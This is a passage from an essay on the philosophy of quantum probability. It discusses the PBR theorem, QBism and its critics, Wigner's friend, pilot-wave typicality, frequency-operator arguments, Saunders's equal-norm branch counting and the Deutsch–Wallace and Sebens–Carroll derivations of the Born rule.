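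In the toy theory $q$ is 1/2, and both systems are in state 1 a quarter of the time. This causes no contradiction because the toy theory has no such joint measurement. For quantum states closer together than these two, the proof needs more devices. Moseley (2014), in *Simpler proof of the theorem by Pusey, Barrett, and Rudolph*, points out that with $n$ devices the probability of a fully ambiguous set is still at least $q^n$, which is small but not zero.

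*Einstein's 1935 Letters to Schrödinger and Popper* (2025) lists the theorem's three premises: every preparation leaves a system in an objective underlying state, separate devices work independently, and the quantum predictions are correct. Independence is the most controversial premise, according to *Is the quantum state real?* (2014), a review of such theorems, and the proof requires it. In *Reality of the quantum state*, Mansfield (2014) allows ordinary correlations between the devices and constructs a model in which different quantum states share an underlying reality. But a weaker theorem, which assumes only that no influence between the devices travels faster than light, still limits how much the states can overlap.

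Dropping independence seems hard to accept, because devices with no apparent connection could then produce correlated spins. The theorem therefore rules out most of what Einstein hoped for. It also applies to non-local and contextual hidden facts, so in nearly any theory that includes underlying states, the quantum state is itself real and can't be mere information about them.

### Results that don't exist yet

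QBists accept the proof but reject its first premise. In *QBism and the Greeks*, Fuchs and Schack (2014) point out that the theorem separates two kinds of hidden-variable theory, and that nothing in quantum mechanics implies that there are hidden variables, by which they mean anything real that determines results or their probabilities. Without hidden variables, the two preparations have no underlying state to share. The other theorems don't apply either, because Bell's four answers and the nine numbers in the square include results of measurements that nobody performed, and QBists think there are no such results.

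*Subjectivists about Quantum Probabilities Should be Realists about Quantum States* (Myrvold 2019) argues that the theorems still hold if the probabilities in them are Alice's credences, although the conclusion is then about what she should believe. If her credences follow quantum theory, she should believe that preparing a spin up along z and preparing it up along x produce different states of reality. She can avoid this only by restricting what she allows herself to theorise about, and Myrvold thinks that no evidence supports the restriction. A QBist could cite Bell's theorem as evidence, since it means that theories of underlying states have to accept something unwelcome, often influences at a distance. That is a reason to distrust such theories, but it doesn't show that they are all false.

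QBists also have to account for the correlations in Bell's theorem. Fuchs and Stacey respond by considering a single particle with four levels, such as one with spin 3/2. Its mathematics is the same as that of two ordinary spins, so Alice can perform counterparts of both measurements on one particle at her own bench and find the same 85.4%. Nobody would infer action at a distance from that result, and Fuchs and Stacey see no better reason to infer it when the two spins are in different cities.

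The comparison with a four-level particle leaves out Bell's reason for separating the spins. When both measurements act on one particle, the first might disturb the result of the second. Separating the spins removes this ordinary explanation. The QBist defence of locality therefore depends less on the comparison than on the claim that results are personal experiences.

### Solipsism and explanation

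QBism is sometimes accused of solipsism because it takes quantum theory to be about one person's experiences. Mermin calls this charge facile. In a reply quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Quantum-Bayesian and Pragmatist Views of Quantum Theory*, he assigns probability 1 to the hypothesis that other people have private experiences like his own. The philosopher Christopher Timpson, a critic of QBism, also rejects the charge. Webster (2026), in *Mutual Recognition in the Philosophy of Physics*, agrees that QBism doesn't imply solipsism but adds that its formal structure gives no reason to reject solipsism. The same is true of de Finetti's account of probability and of arithmetic. The remaining complaint is that Alice can't use quantum theory to say what Bob will experience, only what she will experience when she asks him.

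Timpson (2008), in *Quantum Bayesianism*, considers explanation a more serious problem. Some solids conduct electricity and others don't, although they all contain electrons. Physicists explain the difference by the electrons' quantum states. If those states are somebody's expectations, the explanation seems to show only why a physicist should *expect* sodium to conduct, not why it does.

Fuchs and Schack reply that quantum theory explains things the way probability theory does. Someone who thinks a coin is fair should be nearly sure of getting between 30 and 70 heads in 100 tosses. Probability theory explains why they should expect this, but not why there were, say, 57 heads. Similarly, quantum theory explains why a person with certain beliefs should assign a credence of 1/2 to the result "up", but nothing explains why the result was up.

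This is a good answer for single results, but Timpson asked about a regular difference between materials. His objection resembles Albert's complaint that ignorance can't melt ice, but defenders of credence could answer Albert by citing a fact about the ice and its microstates. QBists have no similar fact to cite. They do think the Born rule reflects something about the world, but the rule is the same for sodium as for glass. Physicists represent the difference between the two materials with quantum states and equations for how those states change over time, and Fuchs and Stacey treat both as personal judgements. Timpson's objection is therefore harder to answer than Albert's.

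Timpson also raises a version of Moore's paradox, the oddity of saying "It's raining, but I don't believe it." A QBist who assigns a probability of 1 must say something like "I'm certain the result will be up, but nothing makes it certain." Fuchs and Schack reply that demanding something in the world that guarantees the result amounts to asking for hidden variables again. The QBist's sentence makes sense in ordinary life, since people can be sure that a friend will keep a promise without thinking that the friend has no choice. But they usually base that confidence on something about the friend, and QBists can't base theirs on the spin's state.

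### Why everyone finds the same half-life

Hydrogen atoms in their first excited state have a half-life of about 1.1 billionths of a second, and laboratories everywhere agree on it. De Finetti's theorem explains part of this agreement, because people who treat the atoms as exchangeable and see the same counts will end up with nearly the same credences. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that QBism may undermine this argument, because it treats a measurement result as personal to whoever experiences it. If Alice sees a counter and Bob reads her report, then strictly they have no data in common. QBists can answer that the two experiences are similar enough for both to learn much the same thing.

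The theorem doesn't explain why counts in different laboratories match. It also doesn't cover a physicist who calculates the half-life before anyone measures it. The calculation requires an equation for the atom's behaviour, and two equally rational QBists could choose different equations. In practice they choose the same one because they have learned from the same century of experiments on hydrogen. This explains why physicists agree, but the success of their calculation looks like luck unless something about hydrogen is responsible for it. A believer in chance can say that all the atoms have the same chance of decaying, but QBists reject chances.

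### Wigner's friend

In 1961 Eugene Wigner imagined a friend in a sealed laboratory. She measures the spin along z of a particle prepared with spin up along x, and sees either up or down. Wigner, outside, applies quantum theory to the whole laboratory and assigns it an entangled state that combines "up, and she saw up" with "down, and she saw down". He thought this absurd because it implied that she was in "suspended animation" until he asked her what she had seen.

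If Wigner asks his friend, he should give each answer a credence of 1/2 on either description. The two descriptions would lead to different bets if he could test the whole laboratory for the entangled state. If he trusts his own assignment, he is certain the test will succeed. Someone who thought the laboratory was in one of the two definite states, but didn't know which, would give success a credence of only 1/2. Nobody can perform this test on a person, but quantum theory has no size limit above which such tests become impossible in principle.

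QBists say there is no contradiction, because neither state describes the laboratory. The friend's state is about what she will experience next, and Wigner's is about what he will experience if he asks her or performs the test. In *Respecting One's Fellow* (2020), the main QBist paper on the puzzle, John DeBrota, Fuchs and Schack trace it to a failure to treat both people fully as agents, as Webster explains. Fuchs and Stacey add that Wigner can assign an entangled state to the laboratory and still believe she is a conscious person who has seen something. Wigner already held part of this view. Fuchs notes in *QBism, Where Next?* (2023) that Wigner's probabilities were about "impressions" and not the true state of the world.

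*Against (unitary) interpretation (of quantum mechanics)* (2024) objects that this makes QBism a hidden-variable theory in practice, because the friend has a result that Wigner doesn't know, and he receives that same result when he asks her. The objection doesn't work for the test of the whole laboratory, because Wigner is certain that the test will succeed whatever she saw. It has some force when Wigner simply asks the friend what she saw. If her answer has to match what she saw, a fact that already exists settles Wigner's result. Otherwise, it is unclear how physicists ever learn from one another's experiments.

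### Gao's protected spins

Gao (2025), in *A no-go result for QBism*, offers a refutation that doesn't assume any underlying state. It uses protective measurement, which Yakir Aharonov and Lev Vaidman proposed in 1993. Suppose a spin is up along an axis at 45° to z. An ordinary measurement along z gives +1 or −1, and the results average 0.71 over many spins prepared this way. If instead a strong magnetic field along the spin's own axis holds its state steady, a weak, slow interaction moves a pointer by 0.71 with only one spin. Further protective measurements along x and y reveal the spin's whole quantum state.

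Gao concludes that the state represents a definite, objective outcome of an interaction, so it can't be anyone's degrees of belief. He argues that quantum theory connects to experience through both the Born rule and protective measurements, and that QBists have ignored the latter.

The argument doesn't succeed. Gao calculates how far the *centre* of the pointer's wave packet moves. To predict where someone will see the pointer, a physicist still needs the Born rule, which in this case gives a probability close to 1 for a position near 0.71. QBists treat that probability as a strong expectation like any other. The same quantum state also gives Alice a credence of 0.854 in "up" for an ordinary measurement along z, so it still represents probabilities.

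Gao also admits that protection requires some prior knowledge of the system. Whoever sets up the field along the spin's axis already knows the state. Someone who doesn't know the field's direction can learn about it from the pointer, much as experimenters learn from a long series of spins in tomography. Gao replies that the agent may need to know very little, perhaps only that an electron is in the lowest energy state of its surroundings. That is true, but it only makes the pointer's reading informative, and QBists never denied that measurements are informative. The argument does raise Timpson's question again, since the pointer would move to 0.71 for anyone who tried the measurement.

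### What QBism keeps and drops

DeBrota and List divide Bell's assumptions into seven theses, which helps to show what has to be given up. All seven together contradict quantum theory, but any six are consistent with it.

| Thesis | What it means | QBism |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement realism | Results are facts of some kind, with well-defined probabilities | Keeps |
| Non-relationalism | Facts hold outright, not relative to something | Keeps |
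| Non-fragmentation | All the facts of a world fit together | Keeps or drops |
| One world | Reality is a single objective world | Drops or keeps |
| Locality | A measurement has no instant effects far away | Keeps |
| Measurement independence | People's choices of what to measure don't depend on each other or on the system | Keeps |
| Non-solipsism | There is more than one observer | Keeps |

QBism keeps measurement realism in DeBrota and List's weak sense, which requires only that results be facts and allows those facts to be subjective. When Wigner's friend sees "up", it is a fact that she does. QBists then have to deny either that her facts and Wigner's belong to one world or that those facts are coherent together. DeBrota and List find support for both options in QBist writings. In "Pluriverse QBism", each person has a complete world, and these worlds overlap. In "Fragmentalist QBism",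 everyone lives in a single world whose facts don't form a coherent whole.

Both options make it harder to explain why laboratories agree. If Alice and Bob have different worlds, something has to make those worlds overlap wherever people compare half-lives. DeBrota and List say the worlds overlap "in suitable ways" and leave the details to future work.

### Healey's advice to agents

The philosopher Richard Healey agrees with QBists that quantum states don't describe the physical world, but thinks a quantum state can be correct or incorrect. *Quantum Theory* (2010) sets out this pragmatist view, on which Born-rule probabilities are authoritative advice about what to expect. Anyone who accepts quantum theory is committed to following that advice. The probabilities aren't frequencies, even in an infinite ensemble, or chances of single events.

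The right credence depends on where someone is in space and time. *Relativistic Constraints on Interpretations of Quantum Mechanics* (2021) quotes Healey's rule, which is to match credence to the chance given the events in one's past light cone. Suppose Alice and Bob share a pair of entangled spins, and Alice finds hers up along z. For her, the probability that Bob's is down along z becomes 1. For Bob, in a distant city, it stays 1/2 until a signal from her measurement could have reached him. Both probabilities are correct, and neither requires anything to travel between the spins.

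This view handles half-lives better than QBism does. On Healey's view, someone who coherently expects excited hydrogen to last an hour not only disagrees with everyone else but also ignores good advice, which would be good even if there were no people to take it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the advice is good because events in the world follow regular statistical patterns, which the right probabilities help people to track. Healey's explanation stops at those patterns, much like Lewis's best-system account. He can say why we should expect hydrogen to decay as it does, but on his view the quantum state doesn't describe anything in the atom that would account for the decay.

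Wigner's friend is a problem here too. Recent statements of the view, such as *Quantum Measurement without Ontology* (2026), allow both measurement results and quantum states to be relative but still call them objective. *Perspectives in and on Quantum Theory* (2026) asks why the statistics of such results should give anyone an objective reason to accept quantum theory, and answers that a result can depend on perspective and still be objective. The question is harder for QBists, who treat each result as a personal experience.

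### Credence in pilot-wave theory

Pilot-wave theory, which Louis de Broglie proposed in the 1920s and David Bohm revived in 1952, returns to hidden facts. In this theory, particles always have exact positions, and the quantum state is a real wave that guides them. The theory is deterministic, and it accepts non-locality, because a particle's velocity can depend on where distant particles are. When a magnet splits a beam of spins evenly into up and down, each particle's result depends on where in the beam it started. Alice's credence of 1/2 is then about the particle's starting position, which she doesn't know.

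Myrvold argues in his 2021 book that pilot-wave theory's probabilities can't be mere credences, because physicists can be ignorant of their values and test hypotheses about them. De Finetti would answer that Alice can treat the particles as exchangeable and learn how often they go up. But this isn't enough for the theory to make predictions. The laws of motion allow 90% of the particles to start where they will go up, and somebody could coherently expect that. The theory predicts half ups and half downs only if something is wrong with that expectation.

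Detlef Dürr, Shelly Goldstein and Nino Zanghì appeal to typicality. They proved that for nearly all initial arrangements of the universe's particles, the frequencies in experiments match the Born rule. They measure "nearly all" by the squared size of the wave, $|\psi|^2$, which is a natural choice because if positions follow this distribution at one time, they follow it at all times. Myrvold accepts that this entitles people to use the measure as a credence, but asks why it would be unreasonable to use another.

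Antony Valentini answers that the wave has mixed the particles by moving them around. In computer simulations, many different starting distributions approach $|\psi|^2$ in this way, although some systems never reach it. Myrvold combines this mixing with reasonable credences about the particles' early positions, as with the roulette wheel, and takes the theory's probabilities to be epistemic chances. The Born rule would then describe a kind of equilibrium, and Valentini has shown that anyone who knew the positions more precisely than the rule allows could do things that standard quantum theory forbids.

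## Quantum ensembles and many worlds

In pilot-wave theory, the Born rule describes how the positions of many similarly prepared particles are distributed. The ensemble interpretation of quantum mechanics also applies the rule to a collection of particles, but doesn't specify what each one is like. Einstein wrote in 1949 that a quantum state describes an ensemble of systems and not an individual one, and the physicist Leslie Ballentine defended this view at length in 1970. On this view, a spin state that gives "up" a probability of 0.854 means that about 85.4% of a large collection of spins prepared that way will turn out up, but implies nothing about any particular spin.

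If a quantum state describes an ensemble, collapse doesn't require a physical jump. After a measurement, the experimenter selects the spins that came out up and describes that smaller collection with a new state.

Single systems behave in ways that seem to call for an explanation, which is a problem for the ensemble view. Electrons sent one at a time through two slits build up a pattern of stripes. If someone closes one slit, more electrons land in some of the places that were dark before. The electrons never meet, so the other members of the ensemble can't be affecting where each one lands. Each electron must respond to both slits, and a theory that only describes collections can't explain how. Since the 1980s, experimenters have also held single ions in traps and watched them jump between a bright state and a dark one. A defender of the ensemble view can treat an ion's successive jumps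 as the ensemble, but the physicist running the trap wants to know about the individual ion.

Einstein expected a deeper theory to specify the properties that the quantum state leaves out, but Bell's theorem and the Kochen–Specker theorem put strong constraints on any such theory. If the spins have no hidden properties, the ensemble interpretation amounts to frequentism about measurement results, and it has the same difficulty with single cases as von Mises's theory.

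### Infinitely many copies

Some physicists hoped that quantum theory itself would connect states to frequencies. The theory has a rule about measurement results that doesn't mention probability. If a system is in an eigenstate of some quantity, meaning that the theory gives that quantity one definite value, a measurement is certain to find that value. David Finkelstein in 1963 and James Hartle in 1968 tried to derive the Born rule from this rule.

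Take $N$ spins in the same state, and let $q$ be the Born weight of "up", meaning the squared length of the "up" component of each spin's state. The share of ups is a quantity that belongs to the whole collection. The frequency operator represents it:

$$F^N = \frac{1}{N}\left(P_1 + P_2 + \cdots + P_N\right)$$

Here $P_r$ picks out the "up" component of spin number $r$. If the collection's state $\Psi_N$ were an eigenstate of $F^N$ with value $f$, applying $F^N$ would simply multiply the state by $f$. The squared length of the discrepancy is

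$$\|F^N\Psi_N - f\,\Psi_N\|^2 = (f-q)^2 + \frac{q(1-q)}{N}$$

As $N$ grows, this goes to zero if and only if $f = q$, which is the Finkelstein–Hartle theorem. With $q = 0.854$, the length of the discrepancy is about 0.011 for a thousand spins and 0.00035 for a million. This seems to show, without assuming anything about probability, that an infinite collection would be certain to have a frequency of exactly 0.854.

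In *Properties of the frequency operator do not imply the quantum probability postulate*, Caves and Schack find gaps in this argument. A finite collection is in an eigenstate of $F^N$ only when $q$ is 0 or 1. Otherwise, its state is a sum of parts, one for each possible number of ups. For spins at 45°, the largest part has 3.6% of the total squared length with a thousand spins and 0.1% with a million, so the state comes no closer to having a single exact frequency. One can call it "nearly" an eigenstate because the parts with frequencies far from 0.854 have small squared lengths, but ignoring them for that reason already treats squared length as something like probability.

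Starting with infinitely many spins doesn't help, because the finite operators don't determine the infinite one. They fix the frequency for endless sequences of definite spins, such as up, down, up, down. But the space of states for infinitely many spins is so large that these sequences don't determine the frequency for an endless row of spins all tilted at 45°. Extending the operator to such states requires choosing a measure over sequences of results. A measure built from squared lengths gives a frequency of 0.854. One built from fourth powers, rescaled to add up to 1, gives 0.971 and agrees with every definite sequence just as well. According to Caves and Schack, Hartle's choice implicitly contained the Born rule.

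In three or more dimensions, one could exclude fourth powers by applying the assumption behind Gleason's theorem to frequencies. But that theorem already gives the Born rule for a single system, without infinite collections. Caves and Schack conclude that we infer frequencies from probabilities, rather than the reverse, in quantum theory as elsewhere. They are committed Bayesians, but this argument does not depend on Bayesianism.

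### Counting outcomes

The many-worlds interpretation, which Hugh Everett proposed in 1957, offers frequentists a different kind of collection. On this view, the quantum state of the universe never collapses. When someone measures a spin, both results occur, and the state becomes a sum of two parts, one in which the detector shows "up" and the observer sees "up", and one in which the result is "down". Contact with air, light and other surroundings makes interference between the parts negligible, a process called decoherence, so each part evolves as if the others weren't there. These parts are called branches, or worlds.

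In the many-worlds interpretation, a single measurement produces an actual collection of results, but the obvious method of counting them gives the wrong probabilities. Suppose outcome A has a Born weight of 2/3 and outcome B has 1/3. There is one A and one B, so counting gives each a probability of 1/2. Repeating the measurement makes the failure worse. After 1,000 runs, every possible sequence of As and Bs exists in some branch, and fewer than one sequence in five billion has A at least 60% of the time, whereas laboratories find A about 67% of the time.

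Counting outcomes also gives unstable results. If a device in the A branch later measures another spin, two branches have A and one has B, so a later event has raised A's share to 2/3. In real matter, molecules cause branching constantly, even in an idle apparatus. Wallace argued in his 2012 book, *The Emergent Multiverse*, that this branching has no natural level of detail. A finer description gives more branches, until at some vague point they begin to interfere, so there is no definite number to count.

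Some still defend branch counting. In *Conquering Mount Everett*, Khawaja argues that vagueness about the number of branches isn't fatal to it, and defends a counting rule as the rational way to assign credences. Because that rule disagrees with the Born rule, Khawaja counts this against many worlds. *Unified Quantum Dynamics* (2025) tries to make counting agree with the Born rule by considering how branches continue to divide after a measurement, so that the number of universes with each result ends up proportional to its Born weight.

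### Saunders's equal parts

In *Finite frequentism explains quantum probability*, Saunders (2024) counts equal-sized parts of the state. Decoherence singles out certain variables in which the branches differ, such as the rough positions of molecules. The state is a wave over the space of possible values of those variables. Saunders divides this space into $n$ cells so that the piece of the wave in each cell has the same norm, which is its length as a vector. The pieces are perpendicular, so by Pythagoras's theorem their squared lengths add up to the squared length of the whole state, and each contributes $1/n$ of it. The probability of an outcome is the fraction of pieces in which it occurs.

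With three pieces, A holds in two of them and B in one, so A has a probability of 2/3. Six pieces divide four to two, with the same result. With four pieces, A has room for two whole ones and two thirds of another, so at least one piece has to straddle the boundary. That piece is a superposition of A and B, like Schrödinger's half-dead cat. Saunders counts it neither for A nor against it, and gives A an interval, from 2/4 to 3/4. In general, if $m$ pieces lie wholly in A and $r$ straddle the boundary, A's probability is the interval

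$$\left[\frac{m}{n},\ \frac{m+r}{n}\right]$$

For "up" at 45°, a thousand pieces can narrow the probability to between 0.853 and 0.854. The Born value is irrational, so no finite number of pieces gives it exactly. Saunders accepts this and regards the intervals as the real probabilities and the exact Born value as at most a limit they approach.

All that remains of the reference class problem is that the cells can be drawn in infinitely many ways. Von Mises would have accepted a different probability for each collection, but Saunders requires that the intervals the permitted divisions give to any one outcome all overlap, so that they could all be true together.

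Equal-norm divisions pass this test. The pieces wholly inside A contribute $m/n$ to its Born weight, and the straddling pieces contribute between zero and $r/n$. Every interval therefore contains A's Born weight, so any two intervals share at least that value.

Saunders models the rule on Gibbs's ensembles. The obvious alternative comes from Boltzmann, who divided phase space into cells of equal volume. In the quantum version, one counts the equal-volume cells where the wave isn't zero. If A fills exactly one of three such cells and there is some wave in all three, A has a probability of 1/3. But we can redraw the border between the other two cells, keeping their volumes equal, so that one contains all the wave outside A and the other is empty. Only two cells are then occupied, and A has a probability of 1/2. The state and the outcome haven't changed, so the counting rule contradicts itself.

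Saunders considers several repairs. Counting only the cells that lie entirely within the wave produces similar contradictions. Adding a tiny amount of wave everywhere, so that no cell is empty, restores consistency. But the probabilities then depend only on volume, not on the quantum state, which Saunders calls "an admission of complete defeat".

### Whether equal norm assumes the answer

Under the Born rule, probability is squared norm. Cutting the state into pieces of equal norm and counting them seems to be the same rule in another form.

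Passing the consistency test doesn't remove the suspicion, because other rules pass it too. Counting cells of equal volume passes if one includes the empty cells. Counting cells with equal amounts of $|\psi|^4$, where $\psi$ is the wave's amplitude at each point, also passes, but generally gives the wrong probabilities. As long as the variables stay fixed, the test can be passed using any quantity that adds up over regions and can be divided finely enough.

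There are better reasons to use the norm than these rivals. The laws of motion preserve it, much as classical motion preserves Liouville volume, and it doesn't depend on the variables used to describe the state. Saunders also proves that the intervals still overlap when different divisions use different variables, a stricter test that the fourth-power rule generally fails.

Saunders's direct answer to the charge of circularity is that norm is a physical magnitude, like the height of a water wave. People can understand how two waves cancel without thinking about probability. That seems right, but it doesn't explain why pieces of equal norm should be equally probable. *Many Retrocausal Worlds* made this objection to an earlier proposal in Saunders's *Branch-counting in the Everett interpretation of quantum mechanics* (2021), arguing that equal probability for equal amplitudes follows neither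 from frequentism nor from the core postulates of quantum theory.

In *Physical Probability and Locality in No-Collapse Quantum Theory*, Saunders tries to supply the missing reason. The main assumption is that a thing's physical probability can change only if the thing itself physically changes. Let $a$ and $b$ be two pieces of the state with equal norm, and let $c$ be a direction perpendicular to all the existing pieces.

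1. Turn $a$ into $c$ and leave everything else alone. The other pieces keep their probabilities, and the total is still 1, so $c$ now has the probability that $a$ had.
2. Turn $b$ into $a$. By the same reasoning, $a$ now has the probability that $b$ had.
3. Turn $c$ into $b$, which now has the probability that $a$ had at the start.

The two probabilities have changed places, but the final state is the same as the initial one because $a$ and $b$ had the same norm. The two probabilities must therefore be equal. If the norms had been different, the final state would have differed from the initial one, and we could not draw this conclusion.

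This is an argument, not a definition, so it answers the charge for equal pieces. But it depends on the assumption about physical change, which Saunders accepts would be wrong for credences. For example, if one of two envelopes contains a banknote, opening the one in London changes what you should expect to find in the one in Paris. To rule out giving A and B a probability of 1/2 each, one must also assume that A has the same probability whether we list it as one piece or two, which people who count outcomes deny.

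A different worry is that decoherence already depends on probability. Interference between branches never vanishes completely, and physicists neglect what is left because it is tiny. Dawid and Thébault (2024), in *Decoherence and Probability*, argue that this is justified only if the size of the small terms already measures how much the possibilities count, so worlds can't emerge before probabilities do. Saunders thinks interference can be understood without probability but leaves much of this question for elsewhere. Dawid and Thébault are fairly friendly to the 2024 proposal because Saunders also describes a version in which the pieces don't have to decohere. Such pieces might provide the weighting they think the theory needs from the start.

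### Ensembles that nobody can see

Nobody can count Saunders's pieces, because each observer sees only one result from each measurement. *An Introduction to the Foundations and Interpretations of Quantum Mechanics* (2026) describes frequentist ideas as ill-suited to many worlds, partly because observers have no access to the other branches. Saunders replies that nobody could observe the ensembles of Boltzmann and Gibbs either, and that his ensembles exist, whereas theirs were imaginary.

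Quantum ensembles help with single cases because every trial has its own ensemble, at its own place and time. Even an isotope with only five nuclei can therefore have a well-defined half-life. This also answers several of Hájek's objections. The drawback, as with Tosh's duplicates, is that laboratory frequencies are only evidence about the probabilities.

Whether to call this frequentism is a matter of taste. The later paper suggests "fractionalism" instead, which seems more accurate to me because the pieces don't come ready-made, as dice throws do.

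A surveyor who divides a field into equal plots and counts how many are under wheat has really measured an area.

The proposal also needs the principle that credence should match the share of equal-norm pieces. After a thousand measurements, some observers will have seen B nearly every time. They occupy a minute share of the pieces, so such a low frequency of A is improbable by definition. But the definition doesn't explain why someone should *expect* not to be one of these observers. Saunders says it is reasonable to give more weight to what happens in more of the pieces, particularly as the observer before the measurement has the same physical relation to each of them. For anyone who wants a proof, Saunders points to a theorem about rational choice.

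### The Deutsch–Wallace theorem

In 1999 the physicist David Deutsch asked how someone who believed in many worlds should bet. Such a person has nothing to be unsure of beforehand, because every result will occur, but still has to decide how much each branch matters when spending money or effort. Deutsch argued that a rational person would weight the branches by the Born rule, and Wallace later turned the argument into a formal proof.

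The main step concerns equal amplitudes (an amplitude is the number that multiplies each part of the state, and its squared size is the Born weight). Suppose a spin has equal amplitudes for up and down. Game 1 pays a prize on "up", and game 2 pays the same prize on "down". Afterwards, the two games leave the world in these states:

$$\text{Game 1:}\quad \tfrac{1}{\sqrt2}\left(|\text{up, win}\rangle + |\text{down, lose}\rangle\right)$$

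$$\text{Game 2:}\quad \tfrac{1}{\sqrt2}\left(|\text{down, win}\rangle + |\text{up, lose}\rangle\right)$$

Now a machine resets the spin to up in every branch where it is down. Both games end in the same state:

$$\tfrac{1}{\sqrt2}\left(|\text{up, win}\rangle + |\text{up, lose}\rangle\right)$$

Someone who doesn't mind the resetting and cares only about how the world ends up must value the two games equally. The games differ only in which result wins, so this person gives up and down equal weight. With unequal amplitudes, the final states would differ, because the larger amplitude would go with winning in one game and losing in the other.

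Suppose outcomes A and B have weights 2/3 and 1/3, and a person wins a prize in the A branch. In that branch, a device then measures another spin that has equal amplitudes for its two results, and nothing depends on which result it finds. There are now three branches with equal amplitudes, and the person wins in two of them. If the extra branching doesn't change the game's value, A must have had a weight of 2/3 from the start. A continuity assumption extends this to irrational weights.

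Wallace's axioms include requirements that preferences rank the options consistently, stay consistent over time, and depend only on the resulting physical state. The most disputed axiom is branching indifference, which says that a rational person doesn't care about branching as such if everyone in the new branches gets the same reward as before. Someone who wants as many winners as possible will disagree, since an extra measurement seems to turn one winner into two. Wallace replies that nobody could act on this preference, because the number of branches isn't well defined. That is a good reply if he is right about the grain of branching, and Khawaja's proposal challenges it.

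Adlam and Barandes (2026), in *Against Many Worlds*, ask why anyone should be rational in this particular sense. In a single world, one could answer that it makes success more likely, but in many worlds nobody can say this until the proof is finished, because the proof is supposed to supply the notion of "likely". Some branches will always contain people who violate every axiom and prosper. The threat of a Dutch book doesn't help, since in some branches the bookmaker fails to collect. Those branches have tiny amplitudes, but we can't dismiss them as improbable before the proof is finished.

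The point about the bookmaker is less damaging than it looks, because a defender of the theorem can, like Ramsey and de Finetti, object to the inconsistency itself rather than to the losses. But consistency doesn't require branching indifference. Someone who cares how many winners there are may be confused about physics without contradicting themselves.

In earlier work, Dawid and Thébault raised a different objection to the Deutsch-Wallace theorem. They argued that it is redundant in practice because scientists learn about quantum probabilities from observed frequencies. In *Is the Deutsch-Wallace theorem redundant?*, March tries to answer them by examining how frequencies could confirm a many-worlds theory at all.

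### Not knowing which branch one is in

In 1998 the physicist Lev Vaidman described how ordinary uncertainty can arise in many worlds. In his thought experiment, an observer takes a sleeping pill before a measurement. Assistants move the sleeper to one room if the result is A, and to another that looks identical from inside if it is B. Both results occur, so two people wake up, one in each room. Each may know the quantum state of the whole universe and still not know which room they are in. This is self-locating uncertainty, and it means that a credence of 2/3 in A can be a credence about being in the first room. Vaidman postulates that credence in a result should be proportional to the squared norm of the branches with that result, which he calls their measure of existence.

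Charles Sebens and Sean Carroll tried to derive the probability of each outcome. Their principle is that my credence about one system shouldn't depend on changes that affect only other systems. Suppose a spin has equal amplitudes for up and down, and a display elsewhere shows a heart in the "up" branch and a spade in the "down" branch. They compare this with the reverse arrangement, in which the heart goes with "down".

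- Changing only the display turns the original arrangement into the reversed one, so my credence in "up" must be the same in both.
- Flipping only the spin *also* turns the original into the reversed one, so my credence in "heart" must be the same in both.
- In the original, "heart" and "up" go together. In the reversed arrangement, "heart" and "down" do.

My credence in "up" therefore equals my credence in "heart", and that equals my credence in "down" in the reversed arrangement. Since "up" has the same credence in both arrangements, "up" and "down" must each get 1/2. If the amplitudes were unequal, flipping the spin would give a different state from changing the display, and the argument would fail at the second step.

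Sebens and Carroll also handle unequal weights by dividing branches into equal ones. *The Quantum Measurement Problem* (2025) points out that their derivation is strictly valid only when the ratios of the amplitudes are square roots of rational numbers. A more awkward limitation is that observers are uncertain about which branch they are in only between the branching and learning the result. Someone deciding whether to accept a bet before the branching doesn't yet have this uncertainty. Vaidman answers that this person should act out of concern for their successors, who will have it.

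Adlam and Barandes object to all arguments from symmetry in this setting. A dartboard's rotational symmetry is no reason to expect darts to land evenly on it unless the thrower also favors no direction. Many worlds has no counterpart to the thrower, because nothing selects a branch for the observer to be in. Similarly, if 43 of the 100 marbles in a jar are red, the fraction 43% becomes a probability only when someone draws a marble.

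Baxter (2026), in *Does Probability Require a Single History?*, replies that many worlds can postulate the Born rule, as collapse theories do. The probability concerns which record a future observer will have, not whether that record exists. Baxter compares this to dealing the four aces to four players. Somebody will certainly get the ace of spades, but the probability that I will is 1/4.

The comparison with collapse is fair when it comes to the values of the probabilities, because a collapse theory doesn't explain why they are squared amplitudes either. The example of the aces is less convincing, because Baxter admits that the players are already different people before the deal, whereas in many worlds all the later observers continue the same earlier one. The card game also has an actual deal, which Adlam and Barandes say is missing from many worlds. Vaidman's example of a sleeper who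 wakes in one particular room better illustrates a question with an unknown answer.

Baxter is more successful against Adlam and Barandes's claim that the "vast majority" of branches don't show Born-rule frequencies, so that believers in many worlds have no reason to expect such frequencies in future. If outcome A has a weight of 0.9, only a minute fraction of the possible sequences in a long series of measurements have A between 85% and 95% of the time, but those sequences have nearly all the Born weight. The claim therefore depends on counting every sequence equally, and Adlam and Barandes themselves say that counting branches isn't well defined. But Baxter can't treat Born weight as a neutral measure either, which is why it has to be a postulate. Adding that postulate gives up part of the appeal of many worlds, whose supporters have often said that it needs only the quantum state and its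 law of motion.

Saunders can deny that probability requires a draw, because a frequentist defines a probability as a share of a collection. If 43% of the marbles in a jar are red, the probability of red is 0.43 even if nobody draws a marble. What a person should expect to draw is a separate question.

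## Whether statistical-mechanical probabilities are quantum probabilities

A gas, like a radium nucleus, consists of quantum particles, and physicists describe its equilibrium with a density matrix, just as they describe a spin. If the gas's probabilities are already in its quantum state, it may not be possible to read them differently from the probabilities of measurement outcomes. That would rule out the reading that seems natural, in which the 0.04% for a radium nucleus is a chance and the near-certainty that a gas will fill its box is a credence.

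### Three preparations, one matrix

Suppose Bob sends Alice a long series of spins, which he prepares in one of three ways.

- He tosses a coin for each spin and prepares it up or down.
- He tosses a coin for each spin and prepares it left or right, along a perpendicular axis.
- He makes entangled pairs, whose results are always opposite along any shared axis, and sends Alice one spin from each pair.

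The density matrices for up and down each have a single 1 on the diagonal. Those for right and left have 1/2 in every place, except that two of the entries for left are negative. The even mixtures are

$$\tfrac12\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix}+\tfrac12\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}\tfrac12&0\\0&\tfrac12\end{pmatrix}=\tfrac12\begin{pmatrix}\tfrac12&\tfrac12\\\tfrac12&\tfrac12\end{pmatrix}+\tfrac12\begin{pmatrix}\tfrac12&-\tfrac12\\-\tfrac12&\tfrac12\end{pmatrix}$$

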